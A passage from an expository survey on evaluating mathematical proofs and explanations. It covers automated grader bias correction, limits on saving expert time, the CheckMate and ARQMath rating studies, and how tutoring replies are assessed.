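| Majority of three | 418 | 107 | 30 |
| All three | 310 | 45 | 76 |

Precision is the share of the grader's passes that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed. The majority vote had higher recall than unanimity (91.2% against 77.7%) but lower precision (74.4% against 85.5%). Requiring unanimity would therefore wrongly reject more than a fifth of the valid proofs.

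About one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed was wrong. Individually, the models passed roughly 10%, 18% and 28% of the proofs that the experts had failed. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have passed only about three of these proofs. They passed 45, so the models evidently tend to pass the same wrong proofs.

### Correcting the average

The experts passed 34.1% of these proofs, the majority vote 41.8% and the unanimous rule 31.0%. Reporting either automated figure uncorrected would misstate the true pass rate.

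Comparing models with an uncorrected grader can be worse still, because its bias may differ from model to model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose a grader marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and several models are right wherever the grader is right and on some other questions too. The grader marks each of those additional right answers as wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

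Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes this bias. Suppose that experts grade n answers chosen at random, that the automated grader marks the same n, and that it also marks N others from the same pool. Write Y for an expert's grade and A for the automated grade of the same answer. The estimate of the average expert grade is

(average of A over the N answers) + (average of Y − A over the n answers)

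For example, if an automated grader gives 5,000 answers an average of 3.1, and its marks for 90 expert-graded answers are on average 0.4 too high, the corrected average is 2.7. A consistent tendency to mark too high cancels out because it raises the grader's average and the error subtracted from it by the same amount. The corrected average is right on average, however bad the grader is.

But a bad grader adds noise. The remedy is to give its grades a weight λ:

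estimate = (average Y over n) + λ × (average A over N − average A over n)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the automated grades. Let σ_Y and σ_A be the standard deviations of the two kinds of grade. If N is much larger than n, the average of A over N hardly varies, and

variance = (σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_A + λ²σ_A²) / n

This is smallest at λ = rσ_Y/σ_A, where it becomes

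variance = (1 − r²) × σ_Y²/n

Expert grades alone have variance σ_Y²/n, so optimal weighting multiplies the variance by 1 − r². The n expert grades then do the work of n/(1 − r²). For the 90 graded proofs, if they were a random sample from a large pool, this gives

one draw of Nemotron: 90 / (1 − 0.563²) ≈ 132

mean of five draws: 90 / (1 − 0.726²) ≈ 190

all three graders: 90 / (1 − 0.803²) ≈ 253

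Five runs of a small, erratic model would thus be worth about 100 extra expert grades. Graders in QEDBench needed 45 minutes per proof, so that many grades would take about 75 hours. The gain would have been smaller on QEDBench's proofs, because GPT-5.2 Pro's verdicts on them correlate with the experts' at only about 0.56.

The weight λ matters most for poor graders. If the two kinds of grade are equally spread out and λ is fixed at 1, a single draw of Nemotron makes 90 expert grades worth only 103, and any grader with r below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than expert grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing λ from the data. With the five-draw grader, 90 extra answers would make the expert grades worth about 122, and 900 would make them worth about 173. The correlation is also uncertain when it is estimated from 90 proofs. A 95% interval around 0.726 runs from about 0.61 to 0.81,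 so the expert grades could be worth anywhere from about 144 to 263.

Majority and unanimity rules work about equally well for estimating a corrected pass rate. In Grayzel's data, the verdicts under both rules correlate with the experts' at 0.72 to 0.73, so using either set would be roughly as useful as doubling the number of expert grades.

### When the correction fails

The expert-graded answers have to be a random sample of the answers whose automated grades are being corrected. The 90 proofs could not be used to correct the grades of the 7,200 attempts, because a different and much stronger model seems to have written the proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues did not try to use them that way. To make that correction, experts would have had to grade a random sample of the small models' own attempts, including empty ones.

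Even a random sample can miss rare failures. The team's extra rule changed about 0.7% of the grades, and a random sample of 90 attempts has about an even chance of containing none of the changed grades. The correction is right on average over many possible samples, but a correction based on the one sample a team has may miss the problem.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the automated grades must not depend on the expert-graded data. If developers rewrite a grader's instructions until its grades match 90 expert grades, its errors on those 90 answers will be smaller than its errors elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. They would need new expert grades to measure the correction. They would also need new expert grades after changing the model version, since a correction measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro would leave Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades about 0.34 too high.

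The method also treats the experts' average grade as correct. If experts tend to overlook the same subtle errors, their average will be too high, and the corrected average will be too high by the same amount.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach, which builds the grader's error rates into the estimate. In its simplest form, the idea is that if a grader passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the true share of right answers is b, then its pass rate is

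P = bt + (1 − b)f, so b = (P − f) / (t − f)

Grayzel's majority vote had t = 0.912 and f = 0.162. If it passed 60% of a new model's proofs, this formula would put the true rate at about 58%. But if the new model's wrong proofs were more convincing and f were really 0.30, the true rate would be 49%. It is therefore risky to reuse error rates from old answers on a new model, especially one that writes more plausible proofs.

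### The limit of a factor of two

The saving in expert time depends on r, which is lowest where experts are scarcest. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a grader agrees with experts no more often than the model it grades is right, any unbiased method that uses the grader's verdicts still needs at least half as many expert grades as expert grading alone. The theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that experts grade a random sample, and that the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time.

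The grader divides the answers into those it passes and those it fails. Let b be the share of all answers that are right, and R the share that are right within a group. The variance that the grader's verdict leaves unexplained is the average of R(1 − R) over the two groups, weighted by group size. Dividing this by the total variance, b(1 − b), gives 1 − r².

Now imagine someone who sees only the grader's verdicts and tries to guess which answers are right. They can follow the verdicts, reverse them, call everything right or call everything wrong. Under the theorem's assumptions, none of these beats calling everything right, which is wrong for a share 1 − b of the answers. So even the best guess within each group, which errs for the smaller of R and 1 − R, errs on average for a share 1 − b. The larger of R and 1 − R is at least ½, so R(1 − R) is at least half the smaller one. Hence

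average of R(1 − R) ≥ (1 − b)/2

1 − r² ≥ [(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b) ≥ ½

Expert grades therefore become at most 2b times as valuable, and 2b is never more than 2. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the factor is at most 1.2, so 90 expert grades would be worth no more than 108.

As stated, the theorem does not cover a model whose answers are mostly wrong, as is common on research problems, but the argument also works with right and wrong exchanged. If one answer in ten is valid, a grader that marks every answer wrong is 90% accurate. In that case, an automated grader that agrees with experts 88% of the time can multiply the value of their grades by at most 1.8.

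High agreement between an automated grader and the experts does not guarantee that fewer expert grades are needed. When 95% of answers are right, a grader that passes 95% at random will agree with the experts about 90% of the time, but the correlation r between its grades and theirs will be zero.

These limits apply most often to research-level answers. The newest models write the answers, and the available graders are usually the same models or older ones. There is rarely a marking scheme and often no reference solution. In that setting, no model got above 0.53 in the study by Ospanov and colleagues. If a proof depends on an idea that the grader could not have found, the grader may also be unable to tell whether the idea works.

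The exception is a task where judging is much easier than solving. OSVerify is designed to create such a task by giving one role only a specific error to confirm. A reference solution can have the same effect. Dorner and colleagues show that if a grader makes only a fraction ε of the mistakes that the model makes, the limit rises to 2/ε. Grayzel's unanimous rule made 121 mistakes on the 1,000 proofs, where failing every proof would have made 341. With right and wrong exchanged, ε is 121/341, or about 0.35, and the limit is about 5.6. The actual factor was only 2.1, so a higher limit does not ensure a large saving.

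Experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons gave similar results. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Replacing the verdicts with the grader's estimated probabilities helped a little. These models are old, but the theorem concerns the grader's accuracy relative to the model's, so it will still apply to better graders if the models they grade improve just as quickly.

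### An accurate average with unreliable grades

A corrected average can be accurate even when many of the individual grades are wrong. The human grades in *RefGrader* had a standard deviation of 2.22 points. With 90 expert grades, adding the five-draw grader would reduce the standard error of the average from 0.23 to 0.16. For a single proof, the best linear adjustment of the automated grade would still leave a typical error of 2.22 × √(1 − 0.726²), or about 1.5 points out of 7. On an olympiad scale, a difference of that size can separate a nearly complete proof from one with a serious gap.

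Grading more proofs by other people or models does not reduce that error. A correction could recover the experts' pass rate of 34.1% from the unanimous rule's 31.0%, but it could not identify which 45 of the 310 proofs that all three graders passed were wrong.

The graders' disagreements do help to direct expert time. In Grayzel's data, the three graders split two to one in favour of 108 proofs, and the experts had passed 46 of these. An expert who read only those 108 would cut the number of valid proofs lost from 76 to 30. The expert would also have to read the 310 proofs that all three graders passed to find the 45 wrong ones among them.

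## CheckMate: users rate correctness and helpfulness separately

An accurate verdict on a proof doesn't show whether the proof helped the person who asked for it. CheckMate was an early attempt to measure both correctness and helpfulness. People use the platform to discuss a mathematical problem with a language model, then rate each reply separately for the two qualities. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used it to test three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4). *PNAS* published the peer-reviewed version in June 2024. Newer models have surpassed all three, so the study is now most useful for its findings about the people who rated them.

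### A conversation, then two ratings

The study ran for two and a half weeks in April 2023. Its 54 problems came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, and covered six undergraduate subjects, including linear algebra and topology. One problem was to show that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean.

Participants chose a subject and rated how confident they were of solving a problem alone. They could then ask a model anything they liked, for up to 20 exchanges, and rated its replies after they stopped. They repeated this with the other two models, on different problems and in random order. Finally, they ranked the three models without knowing which was which, and nobody ranked GPT-4 last.

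The participants were unpaid volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, whom the researchers recruited through mailing lists and their own contacts. They submitted 25 entries containing 261 interactions, each made up of a message and the model's reply. To protect privacy, the researchers stored no identifiers, so they can't be sure the 25 entries came from 25 different people. They released the conversations and ratings as a dataset called MathConverse.

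Both ratings ran from 0 to 6:

| Rating | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | N/A – this response does not contain any mathematical information | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Completely incorrect or nonsensical | Very harmful |
| 2 | Multiple critical maths errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | At least one critical math error or multiple small errors | Unlikely to help, but unlikely to hurt |
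| 4 | One or more minor errors, but otherwise mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
| 5 | One or two minor errors, but almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
| 6 | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

Participants rated helpfulness by how much the reply would help someone solve the problem. Those who already knew the solution had to answer as if they were undergraduates seeing the problem for the first time, so a professor's rating was a guess about what would help a student.

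### Wrong but helpful, right but unhelpful

Among replies with mathematical content, the correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.83. Users found most replies helpful when they thought them correct, but they rated some replies as correct and unhelpful, and others as incorrect and helpful.

One of GPT-4's replies got 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. It was full of errors, but it had the structure of a correct proof and introduced the rank–nullity theorem, a basic result of linear algebra that the user could apply properly. Other replies got 6 for correctness and only 3 for helpfulness, which on this scale means no help at all. Collins and colleagues give excessive length as one cause. In their example, a user asked how to find "such polynomial", and GPT-4 gave four general steps for finding any polynomial, then asked for more details. Shortening this reply would hardly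 have made it more useful, because it did not address the polynomial the user needed.

In over 90% of their opening messages, participants asked for a definition, asked a general question related to the problem, pasted in the whole problem, or asked for help with a single step. People with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often broke it up. Definitions were among the most helpful replies. In later messages, participants more often corrected the model or asked why it had taken a step. The models handled corrections badly, apologising and then repeating the mistake, sometimes for several rounds.

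Participants tended to stop when they had what they needed (both ratings above 4) or had given up (both below 2). One participant recalled stopping because of "a distinct impression that improvement wasn't likely". The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of helpfulness, since a short conversation could be a success or a failure.

### Three experts question GPT-4

Three mathematicians on the team also questioned GPT-4 at length. Their conversations show in more detail how a wrong reply can help.

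William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to show that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no integer solutions when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 noted that a must be odd, wrote a = 2k + 1 and expanded:

aⁿ = (2k + 1)ⁿ = 1 + 2kn + 4s, for some integer s

The left side of the original equation is therefore 2 + 2kn + 4s. But GPT-4 dropped a 1 and set 1 + 2kn + 4s equal to 2ᵐ, so the rest of the proof failed. Hart thought that a person could easily overlook the mistake. He asked for the proof many times, and each attempt had a sensible strategy and a different algebraic mistake. The expansion was still useful, because if n is even, 2 + 2kn + 4s is not divisible by 4, whereas 2ᵐ is. A student who restored the missing 1 would therefore have proved the theorem for every even n.

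Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asked GPT-4 whether there is a positive integer n such that n + 1 is divisible by 1, n + 2 is divisible by 2, and so on up to n + 100 and 100. The least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to 100 works. GPT-4 first answered that no such n exists, then, after some hints, proposed the least common multiple minus 1. A user who can check this answer only has to remove the subtraction to correct it, but other users may be misled, because GPT-4 initially answered that removing it would not help.

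Gowers also found the opposite case. He asked whether the fractions can be matched one-to-one with the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, keeping their order. GPT-4 tried to prove that they can't. When he prompted it, GPT-4 correctly stated a theorem of Cantor's that implies they can, but did not notice the connection. The statement would have helped only a reader who could see why the theorem applied.

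Wenda Li, an expert in formal mathematics, had better results when varying the assumptions of standard problems. But when Li asked GPT-4 whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² is greater than 0, it apologised for its correct answer and said the number was 0. A student who sensibly questions an answer could therefore end up worse off than one who accepts it.

### What a correlation of 0.83 can show

Making models more correct probably makes them more helpful, but several features of the study could have produced a high correlation even if it didn't.

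The same person gave both ratings, so liking a reply or being a generous rater may have raised both. The correlation also combines ratings across very different models and subjects. InstructGPT's replies in group theory averaged 1.8 for correctness and 1.9 for helpfulness, while GPT-4's in linear algebra averaged 5.7 and 5.5. Combining two such groups produces a strong correlation even if the ratings are unrelated within each group.

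Users who couldn't judge the mathematics pose a more serious problem. Some participants who had doubted they could solve a problem rated wrong replies as completely correct. As Hart pointed out, one of these replies contained the false claim that a matrix must equal its transpose. Another participant accepted a false estimate for rational approximations and noticed the error only when reviewing the conversation at the end.

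Mistakes like these can make the correlation stronger. If a user believes a wrong reply and rates it 6 for both correctness and helpfulness, the two ratings match. An expert might have given it 2 for correctness, which would have weakened the correlation. Collins and colleagues suggest having outside evaluators rate the conversations too. That would separate how helpful a reply seemed from whether it was right, but it would use the expert time that CheckMate saves by relying on users.

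The correlation also says little about which of two correct replies is better. Suppose that both ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is plausible given the published spreads for each subject. Among replies with the same correctness rating, helpfulness would still vary with a standard deviation of

1.8 × √(1 − 0.83²) ≈ 1.0 point

That is the difference between "somewhat helpful" and "very helpful", and correctness cannot explain any of it. GPT-4's average ratings hint at this. Its correctness was almost the same in linear algebra (5.65) and topology (5.62), but its helpfulness was 5.47 in linear algebra and 4.88 in topology. With so few problems in each subject, the gap may be due to chance.

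As models improve, this leftover variation matters more. Suppose that errors become rare enough for the standard deviation of correctness to fall from 1.8 to 0.6, while each extra point of correctness still adds 0.83 points of helpfulness on average. The correlation becomes

(0.83 × 0.6) / √((0.83 × 0.6)² + 1.0²) ≈ 0.45

Correctness would matter to users as much as ever, but it would no longer be a good guide to which replies they found helpful.

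### Useful steps in earlier proofs

Collins and colleagues compare their correlation with an earlier result from *NaturalProver* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The NaturalProver model was a version of GPT-3 that wrote proofs using relevant theorems and definitions. Fifteen mathematics students, from undergraduates to PhD students, labelled each step of its proofs as correct or not and as useful or not. A step was useful if it could serve as a hint to someone proving the theorem alone. The students also rated each whole proof from 0 to 5 for correctness and for usefulness.

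| | Steps useful | Steps correct | Proofs useful | Proofs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on proofs only | 25.7% | 28.2% | 20% | 13% |
| Best version of NaturalProver | 46.6% | 35.4% | 45% | 32% |

The best version's output was judged useful more often than correct. The gap for whole proofs is partly due to the scoring, because a proof needed a rating of 4 to count as correct but only 3 to count as useful. The labels for steps had no such thresholds, so they are better evidence. At least 11% of the best version's steps must have been useful despite being incorrect.

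For the plain GPT-3 model, the order was reversed, with a higher percentage of steps correct than useful, so some steps must have been correct but useless. This is likely due to repetition, which the students found in 23% of that model's steps. For example, "Let ABC be a right triangle, then ABC is a right triangle" is true but doesn't advance a proof.

The students read a correct proof of each theorem before they judged the model's version, and could skip any theorem they did not understand. This made them better able to spot errors than a CheckMate participant facing an unfamiliar problem. But after reading a proof they were no longer stuck, so they had to imagine what would have helped. CheckMate's users were more often stuck and could judge whether an answer actually helped them, but their correctness ratings were less reliable.

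### Mathematicians and current models

Gowers has since changed his assessment of the models. In 2023, he asked GPT-4 for a set of at least six primes whose smallest member equals the size of the set. It offered six primes starting at 7 and treated 6 and 7 as equal. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) reports that the newer model produced PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him.

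Many other mathematicians evidently find the models useful. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's report for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use, and none of these figures measures how much time the models saved or wasted.

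CheckMate's warnings about algebra and corrections describe newer models poorly. *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sped up long algebraic calculations by several orders of magnitude. A person still had to step in when sources used different conventions, or when two objects differed formally but played the same role. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who told GPT-5 how he knew its answer was wrong, got a better one, and repeated this for several rounds. Aaronson thought the model could help people who were stuck if they otherwise knew what they were doing.

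That condition explains why wrong replies can still be valuable. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) cites two researchers who used ChatGPT in 2025 to settle a question about a well-known optimisation algorithm. About 80% of its arguments were incorrect, but the researchers could tell which ones to discard. The paper also cites a statistician who found that GPT-5 had skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in. A rating given at the end of a conversation, as in CheckMate, would not reflect that later work.

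Researchers can measure what people achieve with a model instead of relying on their impressions of it. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven people six proofs each to translate into Lean. Participants could use any tools they liked for three proofs and no AI for the other three. Access to tools raised the chance of a correct translation by 30 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 50), but had no clear effect on the time taken. One participant found even wrong suggestions helpful, because they pointed to definitions in Lean's library that were worth considering. Another, who had little experience of Lean or mathematics, left most of the work to AI and translated only one of the six proofs correctly. Seven people are too few to establish that expertise made the difference, but the contrast fits what Hart and Gowers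 saw with GPT-4.

The same team surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025. Unreliability was the most common complaint, mentioned by 73% of those who used AI at least sometimes. They kept using the models anyway, so people can evidently find a model helpful without trusting it.

### When errors are rare and hard to see

Unsure users probably still accept wrong replies, as CheckMate found, and the errors are now harder to spot. In the June round of First Proof, ChatGPT's failed answer to Problem 5 had an error that the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint. Whether users are worse off depends on how fast errors are becoming rarer and how fast they are becoming harder to detect.

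For example, suppose users accept every correct reply. If 40% of replies are wrong and users miss a fifth of the errors, then out of every 100 replies they accept 60 correct and 8 wrong, so 12% of what they accept is wrong. If only 5% of replies are wrong but users miss four-fifths of the errors, they accept 95 correct and 4 wrong, so only 4% of what they accept is wrong. The second group is better off, but their checking lowered the error rate only from 5% to 4%. Their correctness ratings would also be almost worthless as a measurement, because they would approve 99 replies out of 100.

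Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes a more demanding routine in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He says that their objections often save time, but he does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. Few of CheckMate's less experienced participants could have done the critical reading themselves.

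Correct but unhelpful replies will probably make up a growing share of the disappointing ones. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that the main value of academic mathematics is understanding rather than answers. A reader who shares that aim may get little from a correct proof that explains nothing, while someone who only needs to know whether a lemma is true may be satisfied with it. Google DeepMind gave a small number of mathematicians an AI research assistant for their own work, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that some made discoveries with it while others found it less effective. An average helpfulness rating would hide such differences unless it came with a record of what each person wanted.

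Rating every reply also works poorly for long answers. CheckMate limited replies to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so each pair of ratings usually covered one definition or one short argument. First Proof's systems could write up to 12 pages. A user might find the main idea of such an answer very helpful, one lemma wrong and the introduction misleading, and one pair of ratings could not record all three judgements. Welleck and colleagues' step-by-step labels could, but would take far longer to collect.

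## Judging answers for a reader of a given level: forum questions and tutoring

CheckMate's participants judged replies to their own questions. Someone who judges an answer to another person's question has to work out what that person knows, and the question may give few clues. The organisers of ARQMath, a competition for mathematical search engines that ran from 2020 to 2022, told their assessors not to guess what the asker knew, whereas researchers who study tutoring ask teachers to guess what the student knows.

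### Forum answers and an imaginary professor

ARQMath took its questions from Math Stack Exchange, a public forum. Most were at the level of third- or fourth-year mathematics students. Each search engine received a question and looked for useful answers among those that people had written to earlier questions between 2010 and 2018. The organisers pooled the engines' top results, shuffled them and paid students to grade each one. *Overview of ARQMath 2020* (2020) defines four grades:

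| Grade | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 3, high | Answers the complete question on its own |
| 2, medium | Provides some path towards the solution |
| 1, low | Provides information that could help someone find or interpret an answer |
| 0, not relevant | Provides nothing pertinent, or only restates the question |

This scale mixes correctness with helpfulness. A high grade implies a correct answer, but the definitions include no rule for how much an error should lower the grade, and an answer counts as relevant if any part of it is.

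The organisers told assessors to imagine a mathematics professor who would use the answer to help the person who had asked, so that assessors would not have to guess the asker's level. This makes the task clearer, but the grade no longer reflects whether the answer suits the asker's level. Suppose the sixteen-year-old who wondered why √2 is irrational had posted the question on the forum. The advanced answer, which suits a graduate student, would deserve a 3 because it is a complete proof that a professor could explain, even though the pupil has no professor to explain it.

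The first year's assessors were eight mathematics undergraduates and recent graduates. After an introductory meeting, they did three practice rounds. In each round, all eight independently graded answers to the same eight questions, then discussed their disagreements with the organisers, who included a mathematics professor and experienced forum user. The organisers wanted each assessor to be consistent but did not expect all eight to make identical decisions. By 2022 they also selected assessors more carefully. That year, 44 students expressed interest, 11 graded samples, nine passed, and six of those nine worked on this task.

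After each competition, assessors regraded a few questions that colleagues had already covered. The last column below merges the grades into two, with high and medium counting as relevant:

| Year | Answers graded | Share with any relevance | Seconds per answer | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39,200 | 10% | 63 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 2021 | 31,800 | 11% | 83 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
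| 2022 | 34,900 | 23% | 44 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

These kappas are much lower than the graph-theory graders' averages of 0.6 to 0.7, partly because so few answers were relevant. The 2021 values are also very uncertain, because only two of the six questions gave a meaningful kappa. According to *Overview of ARQMath-2 (2021)*, the organisers deliberately reassigned questions with few relevant answers, and on four of the six, at least one assessor found no answer worth a medium or high grade.

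But the rarity of relevant answers does not explain everything. If two assessors each call a share p of the answers relevant, and one of them calls a particular answer relevant, the other agrees with probability

p + κ(1 − p)

In 2020, p was at most about 0.10, so with κ = 0.39 the second assessor would have agreed less than half the time. A single ARQMath grade is therefore poor evidence that an answer is useful.

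The grades are better suited to their actual purpose, comparing search engines over 70 or more questions, where many individual disagreements could cancel out. The assessors produced almost 106,000 grades in roughly 1,850 hours, or about one a minute, compared with 45 minutes per proof in QEDBench. An assessor can dismiss an irrelevant post in seconds, but checking a subtle proof takes more than a minute.

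Researchers still use the data. *MIRB* (2025), a collection of tests for mathematical search, includes the 78 questions from 2022, with an average of 447 graded answers per question.

### Language models answer the same questions

In its last year, ARQMath also accepted newly written answers. Mansouri, Novotný and colleagues report in *Overview of ARQMath-3* (2022) that the organisers had GPT-3 answer each question and mixed its answers with those from the search engines. GPT-3 averaged 1.35 on the scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.61 for the highest-voted human answers to duplicates of the same questions. In a sample checked later, assessors marked only 28.8% of GPT-3's answers as machine-generated, so they evidently could not reliably identify them.

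The organisers could not pay assessors indefinitely, so they tried scoring answers by how many words and symbols they shared with answers already graded as relevant. Across the competing systems, this score correlated at 0.84 with the assessors' average grades. But it placed GPT-3, which the assessors had ranked first, below systems from two teams that copied existing text. Mansouri and colleagues suggest that copying helped because many of the reference answers also came from search engines.

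*Can LLMs Master Math?* (Satpute, Gießing and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test to newer models' answers to the 78 questions. The results are now dated, since the best model tested was GPT-4, but the method has a weakness that newer models would not fix. The team considered it impractical to verify the answers by hand because the questions covered so many areas, so they used each model's answer as a search query and checked how ARQMath's assessors had graded the human answers that most resembled it. On average, 37% of the top ten matches for GPT-4's answers were relevant, compared with 33% for the best earlier search system.

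A false answer can do very well on this measure. One question asked why x³ = a has exactly one solution modulo a prime p when p leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. ToRA, a small model, produced an imitation forum thread that Satpute and colleagues call incoherent and logically false. Used as a search query, the thread raised the number of relevant answers in the top ten from five to eight. Presumably it contained the right terms, such as Fermat's little theorem and the greatest common divisor of 3 and p − 1, and these were enough to retrieve answers that used those ideas correctly.

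GPT-4 failed differently on a question about a plane curve γ whose tangent lines all pass through one point, taken here to be the origin. The asker had a textbook's proof that the curve lies on a straight line but did not understand one step, the claim that γ′(t) = λ(t)γ(t) for some number λ(t). GPT-4 explained at length what a tangent line is but never justified the step. It could have done so almost completely in one sentence, by saying that the tangent line at γ(t) has direction γ′(t) and also passes through the origin, so γ(t) and γ′(t) are parallel. (The point where γ(t) = 0 needs separate care.) The asker had shown exactly what they knew and where they were stuck, which a grader needs to know to judge whether an answer suits the asker.

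### When a complete solution is the wrong reply

Tutors have to respond to a learner's level, and a full solution can leave the learner with nothing to do. In an example from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, a primary school pupil says that 15 − 6 is 11. The reply "Actually, the correct answer is 9" is correct and complete, but does not show the pupil how to get there. An experienced teacher suggested starting at 15 and counting down six numbers.

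Their method, Bridge, splits a response to a pupil's mistake into three decisions: what kind of mistake it is, which strategy to use, and what the strategy is for. The researchers developed Bridge with four experienced teachers and collected 700 excerpts from real online tutoring sessions. Teachers added their decisions and their own replies to the excerpts. Models then wrote replies to the same mistakes, with or without those decisions as input.

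Other teachers compared each new reply with what the original tutor had written, without knowing who or what had produced it. They rated 40 pairs for each kind of reply on usefulness, care, how human it sounded and which reply they would rather use. On the resulting scale, −2 strongly favours the original tutor, 2 strongly favours the new reply, and 0 favours neither:

| Reply | Overall rating |
|---|---|
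| GPT-4, no explicit decisions | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, teachers' decisions | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, its own decisions | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, random decisions | 0.26 |
| Written by an expert | 1.02 |

Giving GPT-4 the teachers' decisions closed more than 60% of the gap between it and the experts. GPT-4 did just as well when it made the three decisions itself before replying, so much of the benefit may have come from deciding first rather than from the teachers' particular choices. The choices still had to suit the pupil, since random ones made the replies worse.

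Wang and colleagues also report that teachers' decisions made GPT-4's replies 76% more preferred. That figure is a rise from 0.54 to 0.95 on one of the four ratings, and it depends on where the scale's zero is. If the original tutors had been better, both scores would have been lower, and the same improvement could have been a much larger percentage. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, later compared seven models with expert and novice tutors on the same pupils' mistakes. They found that the models approached expert quality but used different teaching strategies and language.

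Tutoring can also be helpful and still contain mathematical errors. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on 110 college-algebra problems. The models got 85.5% of the final answers right. Evaluators then posed as students who needed help with 30 problems, and asked each model to guide them without giving the answer away. Two reviewers read the 150 dialogues and found high-quality support in 90% of them, but only 56.6% were free of errors. So at least a third of the dialogues had both high-quality support and a mistake.

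The threshold for high quality was low. Reviewers gave one to four points for each of clarity, feedback, level of support, problem-solving strategies and encouragement, and any total above 10 out of 20 was enough. A tutor rated "fair" on four criteria and "good" on the fifth would pass, and none of the five measures whether the mathematics is right. GPT-4 had the fewest correct final answers in the dialogues, 25 out of 30, yet 28 of its 30 dialogues counted as high quality.

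Gupta and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for whether a dialogue was free of errors, but it can be at most about 0.76, because the reviewers' totals for each model differ by enough to imply at least 18 disagreements. That would still be good agreement. The models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a reviewer who marks only the teaching would miss a newer model's errors in the same way.

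Several benchmarks are meant to stop tutors from simply solving the problem. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) judges replies on eight aspects of teaching and penalises models for revealing the answer. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, 2026) objects that such rules ignore the pupil's situation. A hint helps a pupil who is stuck but gets in the way of one who was about to solve the problem.

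The researchers asked 27 experienced teachers to find moments in real tutoring sessions that called for either more support or more challenge. Several teachers described each of 1,536 moments and were paid $35 to $45 an hour. When more than one teacher commented on whether a moment called for support, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for challenge. The researchers then had language models take over the conversation at these moments, with another model playing the pupil. With minimal instructions, the models often gave too much help and rarely raised the difficulty. They did substantially better when the instructions explained the trade-off between support and challenge.

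The low rate of challenges may partly be a measurement error, because a language model scored the replies. When Zhang and colleagues tested their scoring procedure on human tutors, the model they later used detected 90% of the moments where teachers saw support, but only 55% of the moments where teachers saw a challenge.

### One question about uniform convergence, two readers

These studies involve schoolchildren and algebra students, but the same problem occurs in advanced mathematics. Suppose two people ask: "Continuous functions fₙ on [0, 1] converge to f at every point. Why do I need uniform convergence for f to be continuous?" Convergence is uniform if the gap between fₙ(x) and f(x) becomes small for all x at once, not just for each x separately.

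One reader is a first-year student who has just met the definition of uniform convergence and can't see why convergence at every point is not enough. The other is a researcher in another field whose functions converge at every point but not uniformly, and who wants to know whether the limit could still be continuous. Here are two correct answers.

*The introductory answer.* Each xⁿ is continuous on [0, 1], but the limit is 0 for x < 1 and 1 at x = 1, so convergence at every point is not enough. To see what uniform convergence adds, compare f at two nearby points:

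|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(a)| + |fₙ(a) − f(a)|

Uniform convergence gives a single n that makes the first and last terms small for every x. The middle term is then small when x is close to a, because fₙ is continuous. For xⁿ, no single n works near 1. At x = 0.99, xⁿ drops below 1/3 when n reaches 110, but at x = 0.999 it does so only when n reaches 1,099.

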